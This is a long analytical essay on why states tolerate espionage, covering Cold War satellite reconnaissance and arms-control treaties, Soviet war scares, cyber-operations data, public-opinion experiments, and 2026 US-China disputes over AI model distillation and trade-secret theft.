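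### Why Moscow let the satellites pass

Even so, the Soviet Union tolerated the satellites. In 1950, analysts at RAND, an American research institute, had predicted that Soviet leaders would see them as a violation of sovereignty and a lasting threat. But the analysts also expected the satellites to fly too high to shoot down at first, which would leave Moscow able only to protest, attack ground stations or start a total war.

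Sputnik made it harder for the Soviet Union to protest against satellites passing over its territory, because Sputnik had crossed other countries without their permission. One of Eisenhower's advisers remarked that the Soviets had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing that space was free to all. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Origins of the Rules for Space*, also report that in 1960, after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Charles de Gaulle asked Khrushchev about the cameras in a Soviet satellite passing over France. Khrushchev replied that he objected to spying from aeroplanes, not from satellites.

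Elsewhere Soviet officials condemned both, and in 1962 their government was still trying to get the United Nations to outlaw spy satellites. It dropped the idea in 1963, by which time it had photographic satellites of its own, the first of which had worked in 1962. Reciprocity therefore explains the change at least as well as a belief that being watched was good for peace. The Soviet Union's inability to stop foreign satellites also explains it, at least until it began testing a satellite interceptor in 1968.

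After that, inability was a weaker reason for restraint. Soviet interceptors were crude but could threaten satellites in low orbits, yet neither superpower ever attacked the other's satellites. The United States had kept its own anti-satellite work small, hoping Moscow would do the same. It had also found that a nuclear explosion in space would damage its own satellites as well as Soviet ones. By the end of the 1960s, each side had a great deal to lose from a fight in orbit.

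### How the treaties of 1972 protected spying

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the interim agreement contain nearly identical three-part clauses on checking compliance.

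Each side may use its "national technical means" of verification, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. That condition permits a camera in orbit but not a spy plane in Soviet airspace or an agent in a missile factory. Neither government defined "national technical means" or mentioned satellites. The vague wording let both governments protect their satellites without publicly admitting they had any.

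Neither side may interfere with the other's technical means when they are used to check compliance with the treaty. A government that shot down, jammed or blinded a satellite doing this would itself be breaking the treaty. This gives the satellites a protection that ordinary spying doesn't have, since the target gives up its right to defend itself against them.

Finally, neither side was allowed to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded checks on the treaty. This went further by requiring the target to leave some things visible. There was an exception for existing ways of building and repairing weapons, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could keep doing so. The ban covered only what the agreements limited, so the Soviet army could still hide a new tank.

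Both sides could take their complaints to a joint commission, which met in private. In the 1970s the Soviet Union objected that the United States was covering its missile silos with shelters during construction work. Washington said the shelters kept out the weather, and later made them smaller. American officials complained that Soviet concealment was increasing, and the increase stopped. In 1983 an American satellite found a serious breach, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

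These clauses are the best evidence for the mutual-benefit explanation, because two rivals promised in writing not to interfere with each other's spying. The Soviet Union had its own reason to agree, because satellite monitoring spared it the foreign inspectors it had always refused. But the clauses protected only spying that both sides already did and neither could easily prevent, and both governments went on jailing human spies.

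### The war scare of 1927

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, observes in his essay *Spies as Agents of Peace* (Engelsberg Ideas, 19 August 2022) that spy scares have long accompanied fears of invasion. One of his examples is the Soviet Union in 1927, when a panic over British espionage grew into a brief but intense war scare.

On 12 May 1927 British police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, looking for a missing army manual, which they didn't find. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, justified the raid by reading out to Parliament Soviet telegrams that British codebreakers had deciphered, and Britain broke off diplomatic relations that month. Few governments have broken off relations over spying, though Baldwin's ministers were at least as angry about Soviet propaganda in China and Soviet support for British strikers. The disclosure led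 Moscow to switch to a cipher that the British couldn't read.

In June a Russian émigré assassinated the Soviet envoy in Warsaw. The Soviet secret police shot twenty people in response, the government blamed British agents, and ordinary people began to hoard food. No country was about to invade. Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister, later told the journalist Louis Fischer that he had come home from Europe that summer and tried to calm everyone down. He said he stopped when a colleague explained that they knew there was no danger but needed the scare to use against Trotsky, Stalin's rival.

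The panic was therefore partly staged, but it worked because it was believable. Britain had sent troops and secret agents into Russia during the civil war less than ten years earlier, and some of those agents had plotted to overthrow the Bolsheviks. Soviet officials who remembered this saw a British spy as a sign of another attempt. Rovner suggests that clumsy intelligence collection by inexperienced agencies can be impossible to distinguish from subversion, and in the 1920s neither side had tried very hard to keep the two separate.

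### RYAN and Oleg Gordievsky

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs of these preparations. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack. KGB officers in London had to report how many windows were lit at the Ministry of Defence at night and how many cars were parked outside. They also had to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid.

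Much of this is public because of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been working for British intelligence since 1974 and later published the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. By his account, his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported signs of one because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters took the reports as confirmation.

RYAN, the Soviet operation to detect Western preparations for a nuclear attack, was badly designed. An officer who saw lights on at midnight couldn't tell war planning from a budget deadline, and nobody in Moscow had asked for evidence that the West was not preparing to attack. A spy who is often wrong can still be useful if he sometimes overstates the threat and sometimes understates it, but RYAN's mistakes all overstated it.

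In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and KGB headquarters sent its stations an anxious message. How close the exercise came to causing disaster is still in dispute. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders hadn't believed war was imminent, but in 1990 a board of presidential advisers judged that conclusion too complacent. The historian Simon Miles rejects the idea of a war scare in his article *The War Scare That Wasn't*.

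Gordievsky had meanwhile been telling the British how frightened some people in Moscow were, and the British passed this on to Washington. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. It is hard to know how much of the change was due to Gordievsky, because Reagan was already leaning towards negotiation and 1984 was an election year.

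RYAN collected outward signs and left headquarters to guess what they meant, whereas Gordievsky knew what the people at headquarters were thinking. He could therefore correct a mistake about intentions, which a photograph of an airfield could not have done. Information about intentions usually comes from a traitor or an intercepted conversation, and governments resent both far more than they resent satellites.

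The KGB recalled Gordievsky in May 1985 and interrogated him, and British officers smuggled him out through Finland that July. A Soviet court sentenced him to death in his absence. Britain and the Soviet Union each expelled 31 people that September, and relations recovered. If Gordievsky made a nuclear war less likely, he helped the Soviet Union as much as Britain, but that made no difference to how Moscow treated him. In 1963 Moscow had shot Penkovsky, who helped show Washington that the missile gap was imaginary.

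A target can't reward a spy for reassuring its rival when it doesn't know what he has said. This is a large problem for the mutual-benefit explanation of human spying. The Soviet Union knew roughly what an American satellite could see and could decide what to leave in view, but it could only guess how much damage Gordievsky had done.

### Israel's attack in June 1967

Before the Six-Day War, Israeli intelligence knew where Egypt parked its warplanes and when its pilots came and went. An Iraqi pilot had defected in 1966 with a MiG-21, the same type as Egypt's best fighter, so Israeli pilots could practise against one. On the morning of 5 June 1967, the Israeli air force attacked after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed, while many senior officers were still on their way to work. Within hours it had destroyed most of Egypt's planes on the ground.

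A false report, rather than Israel's intelligence, helped cause the crisis. In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff flew to Syria and found no sign of them, but President Nasser had already begun moving his army into Sinai, and he continued. He demanded the withdrawal of the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Accurate information was available to him, but he didn't use it, perhaps because backing down had become too embarrassing.

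Israeli intelligence made attacking first look like the best way out. Israel had called up its reservists and couldn't keep them away from their jobs for long. Its information could also go out of date, since Egypt could have spoiled the plan by changing its patrol times. In the bargaining theory of war, this is a first-strike advantage with a time limit.

In 1965 Syria hanged Eli Cohen, an Israeli agent who had befriended its ruling circle. Israel and its neighbours had never made peace, and they treated each other's spies accordingly, so the case is of little use in explaining why states tolerate espionage.

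### Whether politics matters more than technology

Rovner thinks that in cases like these, politics matters more than how close the spying is. Governments can put up with being watched when relations are "dull and predictable", but even a distant satellite looks sinister when relations sour. He therefore doubts the appealing idea that better technology should make spying safer by letting states do it from farther away, though he calls his view an intuition and the question open.

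The cases of alarm fit his view well. Britain and the Soviet Union in 1927, the superpowers in the early 1980s, and Israel and Egypt in 1967 already expected the worst of each other before any spy reported anything. Anti-satellite testing fits too, since the Soviet Union stopped its tests in 1971, when relations were improving, and resumed them in 1976, when they were getting worse. The new American satellite that could send back pictures almost instantly was launched only in December 1976, months after the tests resumed, so it is unlikely to have been the main provocation. In 1975 American officials accused the Soviets of blinding satellites with lasers, but the Defense Department later decided that the most likely cause was a gas pipeline fire. A few years earlier, when relations were better, officials might have looked for an accidental cause first.

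The Soviet Union got used to satellites overhead in 1961 and 1962, while the Berlin Wall was going up and Soviet missiles were in Cuba. The photographs were calming Washington in the same years. This fits badly with the idea that tolerance depends on dull, predictable relations. The U-2 and Corona photographed much the same places within months of each other, but Moscow shot down the plane and protested publicly, then left the satellite alone. Politics hardly had time to change in between. The satellite's greater distance did matter, though partly because it put the satellite out of range.

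The photographs of 1961 both calmed people and tempted them, so the cases also don't divide neatly into calming facts, such as missile counts, and tempting ones, such as the locations of airfields. Information about a rival's weak points seems most dangerous when acting on it would leave the rival unable to hit back, which depends on the weapons as well as the politics. Israel in 1967 could hope to destroy the Egyptian air force and win outright. Kennedy couldn't be sure of finding every Soviet missile, and a few would have been enough to kill millions of Americans.

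Rovner's argument is stronger on hacking. Digital spying is hard to tell from preparation for sabotage, but he finds no evidence that it has led to a crisis between great powers. The United States and China have accused each other of it for years without military escalation. He adds that a crisis could occur if such spying were discovered while both sides were mobilising for war.

Governments keep trying to escape observation, whatever good it does. In the late 1970s, when the ban on concealment was already in force, Soviet spies sought secrets from American defence contractors that would help their own side hide from American sensors. In the nineteenth century armies looked for ways to bring down each other's observation balloons, and in the twentieth they did the same with planes. The United States destroyed one of its own old weather satellites in a test in 1985, China did so in 2007,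 and Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in 2021. All three governments depend on satellites to watch the others, which may be why each has so far practised only on its own. Early and Gartzke have looked for the effect of reconnaissance satellites on conflict in data from many countries, rather than relying on a few famous cases.

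## Statistics, surveys and war games on spying and escalation

The main statistical evidence that watching a rival prevents war concerns satellites. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared which states had reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010 with a record of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They treated one state in each pair as the potential aggressor and the other as the potential target, and counted only disputes with high casualties. These were significantly less likely when either state had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

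The finding held after they allowed for the two states' power, the distance between them, their alliances and any continuing rivalry. "Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect could still be small. Neither the abstract nor their Lowy Institute article gives a figure for how far satellites lowered the risk. Serious disputes are so rare that halving the risk would have made no difference to most pairs of states, though preventing one war between nuclear powers would matter a great deal.

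Early and Gartzke argue that a state with satellites is hard to surprise. It also expects a warning of any attack, so it has less reason to strike first out of fear. That explains why satellites protect their owners, but the two states were also safer when only the potential aggressor had them. In that case, they argue, the weaker side makes concessions instead of fighting, because everyone knows what satellites reveal and it can't easily counter them. The watched state gets peace on worse terms, much like the weak state in the bargaining example, where a perfect spy prevented the war and the state employing him kept everything saved by avoiding it.

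### Whether satellites deserve the credit

The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had nuclear weapons before they had spy satellites, and fear of nuclear war could keep such states from serious fighting whether or not they can photograph each other. Early and Gartzke don't list nuclear weapons among the factors they controlled for, though they give those factors only as examples. Controlling for national power wouldn't remove the problem, because the standard measure counts things like soldiers, steel and population, not nuclear weapons.

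No spy satellite worked before 1960, so all evidence from the 1950s, including the Korean War, comes from a period without them. Anything else that made great powers more careful after 1960 could be mistaken for an effect of satellites. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing the same pairs of states before and after one of them acquired satellites, at different dates for different pairs.

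Some of the bias may run the other way, because a government with dangerous neighbours has more reason to pay for satellites. That would make satellite owners look more warlike, and satellites less useful, than they really are.

The record of disputes also has faults. Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, found that it mixes military action between states with incidents that count only because a government protested at another state's treatment of private citizens. They think this biases most analyses, and that looking only at fatal disputes doesn't fix it. Early and Gartzke's focus on high casualties probably helps, since incidents such as the seizure of a fishing boat seldom kill many people.

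Two invasions show the limits of the argument that satellites deter attacks. Iraq was buying satellite images from France when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, an American military paper from the 1990s. Russia's army gathered in full view of the world before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In an article for 360info, Gartzke and Early write that Putin could not achieve strategic surprise, so he used the visible threat to make demands, and many observers thought he was bluffing. They compare satellites to security cameras, which deter crime in general although some people commit crimes in front of them. That is a fair defence of a statistical tendency, but the invasion of Ukraine also suggests that satellites mostly deter attackers who need surprise, and that a leader who expects to win without it can ignore them.

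Early and Gartzke don't think satellites are representative of espionage in general. Most spying stops working when the target learns of it, because the target arrests the agent or repairs the network. A state that secretly discovers a weakness in its rival's defences can't easily use it as a bargaining threat, since the rival would then fix it. The state is therefore tempted to save the secret for an attack. On this reasoning, moles and hackers could make war more likely even if satellites make it less likely. Researchers can't run the same test on human spies because intelligence services keep secret where they had agents.

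### How rivals responded to hacking

Hacking leaves a better public record than human spying, because victims and security companies often publish what they find. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, each of which could include thousands of break-ins. They divided the operations into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of a network), then checked whether the target hacked back within a year.

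The target responded in 89 cases, or 33 percent. In 54 of those the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Of the other 35 responses, 25 were American operations against persistent Russian and Chinese hackers. Targets usually responded at or below the severity of the original intrusion, and espionage in particular led to little escalation. On a ten-point scale of severity, no response scored above 6.

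The 33 percent figure is rough. Valeriano and Jensen counted only retaliation by hacking, so it leaves out indictments, sanctions and expulsions. The American response to Chinese commercial hacking, for example, included both covert retaliation and the 2015 agreement. The figure may also include hacks that weren't retaliation, because rivals often hack each other and a state that hacked its rival within a year of an intrusion might have done so anyway.

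The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the same data, with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them, disruption 28 percent and degradation about 11 percent. None scored above 6 for severity, and only 2.8 percent led to any concession by the target. Destructive hacking can provoke a stronger response. After Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause.

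Valeriano and his colleagues began with pairs of states that were already long-standing rivals, as the Institute for Defense Analyses explains, so their data can't show how Germany treats American spying. The data do show that states can hold back without being friends, which is a problem for the prediction that friends should tolerate more. But the data don't explain why the rivals held back. Rivals that all hack have reciprocal reasons for restraint, but most of these operations may also have done too little harm to be worth a quarrel.

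### Spying by other means

Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, argues that restraint is unsurprising because hacking between great powers has little to do with war. Rival intelligence services compete to collect and exploit information, undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and position assets for a possible future conflict. No service wins outright, and threats will not persuade one to stop collecting. Rovner suggests that states may tacitly tolerate each other's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which would bring a fierce response.

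This contest includes sabotage and political interference, which targets usually punish more severely than espionage. We therefore can't infer from the label "intelligence contest" which secret acts a state will tolerate.

In 2020 the *Texas National Security Review* asked six scholars whether Rovner's description was right, and they were almost evenly divided. In the resulting collection, *Policy Roundtable* (Chesney, Smeets and colleagues), Rovner adds that intelligence services follow tacit rules, as the CIA and the KGB did, because the diplomatic consequences of breaking them would outweigh the information gained. He also asks when and why states tolerate foreign spying, and says of a theory that would explain this, "No such theory exists, to my knowledge."

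In a traditional intelligence contest, writes Michael Warner, the historian of US Cyber Command, each side accepts that stopping all of the other's spying would not be worth losing the knowledge it steals itself or staying constantly vigilant. This explanation combines reciprocity with the effort of resisting. But Warner doubts that hacking still works this way, because secrecy used to keep such operations small, whereas the Russian company that posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election could reach millions of people.

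Jon Lindsay replies that greater scale makes intelligence more important without changing how it works. He also thinks Cyber Command has an interest in describing its work as military, since that helps a new organisation gain funding and independence. The US Air Force once benefited in the same way from the theory that bombing alone could win wars.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett raise the most serious problem with tolerating espionage. A hacker can make a small gain and keep it because the victim doesn't know, can't respond or doesn't want to. Repeated against hundreds of companies, these gains could shift the balance of power even if no single theft justified a strong response. Fischerkeller and Harknett still expect both sides to stay below armed conflict. But a target that judges each intrusion separately could tolerate a total loss that it would never have accepted all at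 once. Datasets that grade incidents one at a time would not show this total either.

### When collection looks like preparation

A target can show restraint more easily when it knows that an intruder only wants information, but Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that it often can't know. A government that wants the option of shutting down a rival's power grid in wartime has to break in long beforehand, study the system and keep a way back in. A government that only wants to read documents begins in much the same way, and another may break in purely for defence, to see what the rival's hackers are planning. This is the security dilemma again, because each intruder may believe its own motives are harmless.

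Rovner quotes an FBI warning that Russian hackers were using compromised routers for espionage and to "potentially lay a foundation for future offensive operations". American officials knew the routers were compromised but had to guess what the hackers planned to do with them.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, considers how hacking could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a war. One side might find hackers in its networks who seemed to be preparing a major attack and respond with force. Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence of such escalation.

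Valeriano and Jensen are among the sceptics, but they accept part of Buchanan's reasoning in their Cato paper. They warn that if the United States hacked its rivals more aggressively, great powers would probably start to assume that every intrusion, including espionage, was preparation for attack. On this view, restraint depends on policy, so past data are a weaker guide to what happens after the policy changes.

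The data also come mostly from periods without a major crisis. In 2022 the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* noted that nobody had seen cyber operations used in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that hacking can ease or raise tensions depending on the circumstances. If so, the many intrusions that did not lead to escalation in ordinary years are weak evidence of how a state would react to one discovered in a crisis.

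### What the public wants

According to the deniability explanation, publicity is dangerous because voters demand retaliation, a claim that surveys can test. In a poll taken after the 2020 discovery that Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software updates to spy on American agencies, 42 percent of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, by hacking or physical means. Another 42 percent preferred sanctions, 9 percent a public denunciation and 6 percent no response. But more than two thirds wanted offensive retaliation for a hypothetical Russian "physical, in-person attack" that stole large amounts of personal data, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*.

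The method of theft therefore seems to matter as well as what is stolen, although the word "attack" may have suggested violence to some respondents. The poll gives limited support to the argument about deniability. Most respondents wanted more than a protest, and sanctions are harsher than a tolerant target's normal response. But people tell pollsters they want many things they would never base a vote on, and the poll doesn't show that any leader felt pressure to act.

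Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that the public is less willing to retaliate against a cyber operation than against a physical one with the same effects. *Responding to Uncertainty*, which reports their result, also cites studies in which people supported retaliation for hacking that killed someone but preferred restraint in response to election interference.

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary event at once to see which ones change people's answers. Americans generally supported retaliation in kind, but they were willing to go further as economic damage and casualties rose, and they wanted harsher responses to terrorists and state agencies. This fits the idea that harm determines the response. The experiment is less informative about spying, which usually kills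 no one and does damage that is hard to price.

Doubt about who was responsible also lowers public support for retaliation. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, respondents were less supportive of economic, diplomatic or military responses when the evidence was less certain. The effect was stronger when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival, so a denial might help an ally caught spying more than it helps a rival. The respondents had to rely on what the researchers told them, though, whereas a real government can influence how certain the public feels.

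For the largest of these experiments, reported in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano had the polling company YouGov survey about a thousand adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised an imaginary country, Green, in a crisis with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether Green could respond with cyber operations, creating four versions of the story.

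| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Lowest and highest share choosing to escalate in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% | 8.4–11.0% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 14.0–16.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% | 4.8–6.0% |

Nationality made much more difference than hacking did. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations aren't inherently escalatory and may offer a way out of a crisis. They note that about 53 percent of Russians chose to de-escalate when they had cyber options, compared with about 49 percent when they didn't. But a gap that small between groups of 500 could easily be chance. They also note that 110 Americans chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, and 66 did when they had them. That difference is bigger, but adding choices to a list usually draws some people away from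 the ones already on it.

Jensen and Valeriano think these results cast doubt on Buchanan's argument, but they are a weak test of it. Buchanan is concerned with officials who find an intruder in an important network and have to guess what the intruder intends. The respondents were ordinary people reading about a hypothetical dispute, and none of them had to worry that the other side was about to cut off the power.

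### What players did in war games

War games put players under more pressure and often use people with relevant experience. The Atlantic Council brief describes Schneider's comparison of war games held between 2011 and 2016. In those games, government officials were reluctant to escalate and used offensive cyber operations only after conventional military strikes, because they worried that cyber operations would increase the risk of nuclear war. A 2016 study by Jensen and David Banks for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that players avoided the most powerful cyber attacks, even in military disputes.

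People who think hacking is stabilising often cite these results, but Schneider's players held back partly because they thought cyber attacks were dangerous. Officials who believe that might be alarmed to find a foreign intruder in their own military networks. The games show restraint in launching attacks, not tolerance of spying. To test tolerance, a game would have to let players discover an intrusion whose purpose was unclear, then vary whether the public knew about it and whether the players had their own spies to protect.

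### The spying nobody counts

Researchers' counts of incidents vary widely. Heidelberg University's *Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON)* lists 1,265 for 2000 to 2019, about three times as many as the rivalry dataset lists for nearly the same period. It includes attackers and victims that aren't states. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) lists 2,889 up to May 2024, collected from public sources. According to EuRepoC's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict*, intelligence agencies and military commands keep most of the relevant data secret.

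Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, argue that researchers can still learn a lot, because hackers leave clues in their language, methods and motives. They accept that researchers mostly can't study failed and undiscovered intrusions, but argue that an intrusion nobody notices can't cause a crisis. This is a fair defence for research on whether hacking starts wars. For a study of tolerance, the larger problem is spying that the target discovers and keeps quiet about.

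Suppose a state discovers 400 intrusions into its networks by a rival, publicizes 100 of them and retaliates for 33 of those 100. A researcher who sees only the public cases will report that a third led to retaliation. The true share of discovered intrusions that led to retaliation could be much lower or higher without changing the public record. It would be about 11 percent if the state secretly retaliated for 10 of the 300 unpublicized cases, and about 46 percent if it secretly retaliated for 150.

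As with Taylor's exposed operations, the public cases probably make targets look harsher than they are, so the lower figure is more likely to be right. But states sometimes retaliate in secret. After Russia broke into US Defense Department networks in 2008, the United States responded with an operation called Buckshot Yankee. Officials did not disclose it until 2010, so a count made in 2009 would have missed it.

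Undiscovered cases also distort the recorded mix of operations. A hacker who knocks a ministry's website offline usually wants people to notice, while a competent spy doesn't, so espionage must make up more than 61 percent of rivals' operations against each other. The public record may also capture some countries' operations better than others'. The Modern War Institute says that people from US government agencies contributed to the rivalry dataset and that its compilers can't remove the resulting bias, though the latest version includes more American operations than earlier collections did. If American hacking is still undercounted, the data will overstate how restrained the United States is and how often it is the victim rather than the attacker.

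## How the United States and China have handled disputes over AI secrets

Since 2024, American officials have accused Chinese engineers and companies of taking secrets from the American AI industry. In 2026 the two countries' presidents met several times to preserve a trade truce, so American officials repeatedly had to decide how much of it to risk over stolen technology.

### Insiders, hackers and paying customers

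The best-documented theft was by an insider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of the company's confidential AI material to his personal cloud account. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he was secretly dealing with a Chinese start-up that he hoped to join as chief technology officer, and he later founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and said he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

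Hacking would be the most direct way to steal a finished AI model, because anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model. There is little public evidence of such thefts, either because foreign hackers seldom get into AI companies or because nobody has reported it when they do. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but not into the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI concluded that he had no ties to a foreign government. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the US electronic spying agency, joined the FBI in warning about a Chinese-linked hacking group called QTFY, but the attacks they described were on military and infrastructure targets.

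The largest dispute concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This works best with questions in areas where the developer's model is weak, such as difficult programming problems. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights or code, but its own model gains some of the same skills for much less than it would cost to develop them independently.

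This differs from ordinary espionage because one company collects the information from another and gets the same kind of answers that any customer pays for. It most clearly breaches a contract, the AI company's terms of use. But Chinese developers allegedly tried hard to hide what they were doing. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes fraudulent accounts and deliberate efforts to get round the American companies' defences. If a Chinese ministry had ordered the work and collected the results, it would look much more like spying.

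### The accusations of 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies in a memo that actors based mainly in China were using proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricking American models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House promised to share what it knew with AI companies and help them coordinate. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander". In the Lawfare newsletter *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) enjoyed the "governmental fist-shaking" but doubted that it would frighten any Chinese lab.

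President Trump went to Beijing in May as planned. On 25 June, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that China combined hacking, human agents, academic collaboration and investment to steal technology, and that this had been instrumental in its military and economic rise. Some witnesses and lawmakers agreed that Beijing's campaigns needed checking but warned against measures aimed at students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are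 targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

That month Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3, and the administration hardened its language. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft" and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being noticed. Beijing told Washington to stop politicizing technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

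On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of words) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. One method was to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. They objected to the unauthorized access and to the scale of the copying, which they took as a sign that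 distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy, according to CyberScoop.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's part. They said that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". With that wording, they did not accuse Beijing of ordering or paying for the companies' actions, or of breaking the 2015 commitment on commercial hacking, in which each president promised not to conduct or knowingly support such theft.

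Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", credited China's progress to self-reliance, and called for more cooperation on AI. Neither government called off the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping already being planned for later that month. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that AI was expected to be on the agenda.

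On 25 September, seventeen days after three American security agencies accused some of China's leading technology companies of systematic theft, the White House announced during Xi's visit to Washington that the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November. China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each side would ease tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

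### What Washington did and what it held back

The United States first dealt with Ding through the criminal courts. Agents arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The judge later dismissed the economic espionage counts and sentenced Ding to twelve months in prison for theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). By comparison, Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aviation secrets, was sentenced to twenty years.

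On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with its seed investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department acted under a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. Congress had China largely in mind, but the government did not use the law for three years and first applied it to a Russian broker of stolen hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

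The October sanctions were fairly mild. They forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, but they don't freeze the entities' assets. Investors got until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings (EconoTimes, *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft*, 2026). None of the five was among the six companies named in the September advisory.

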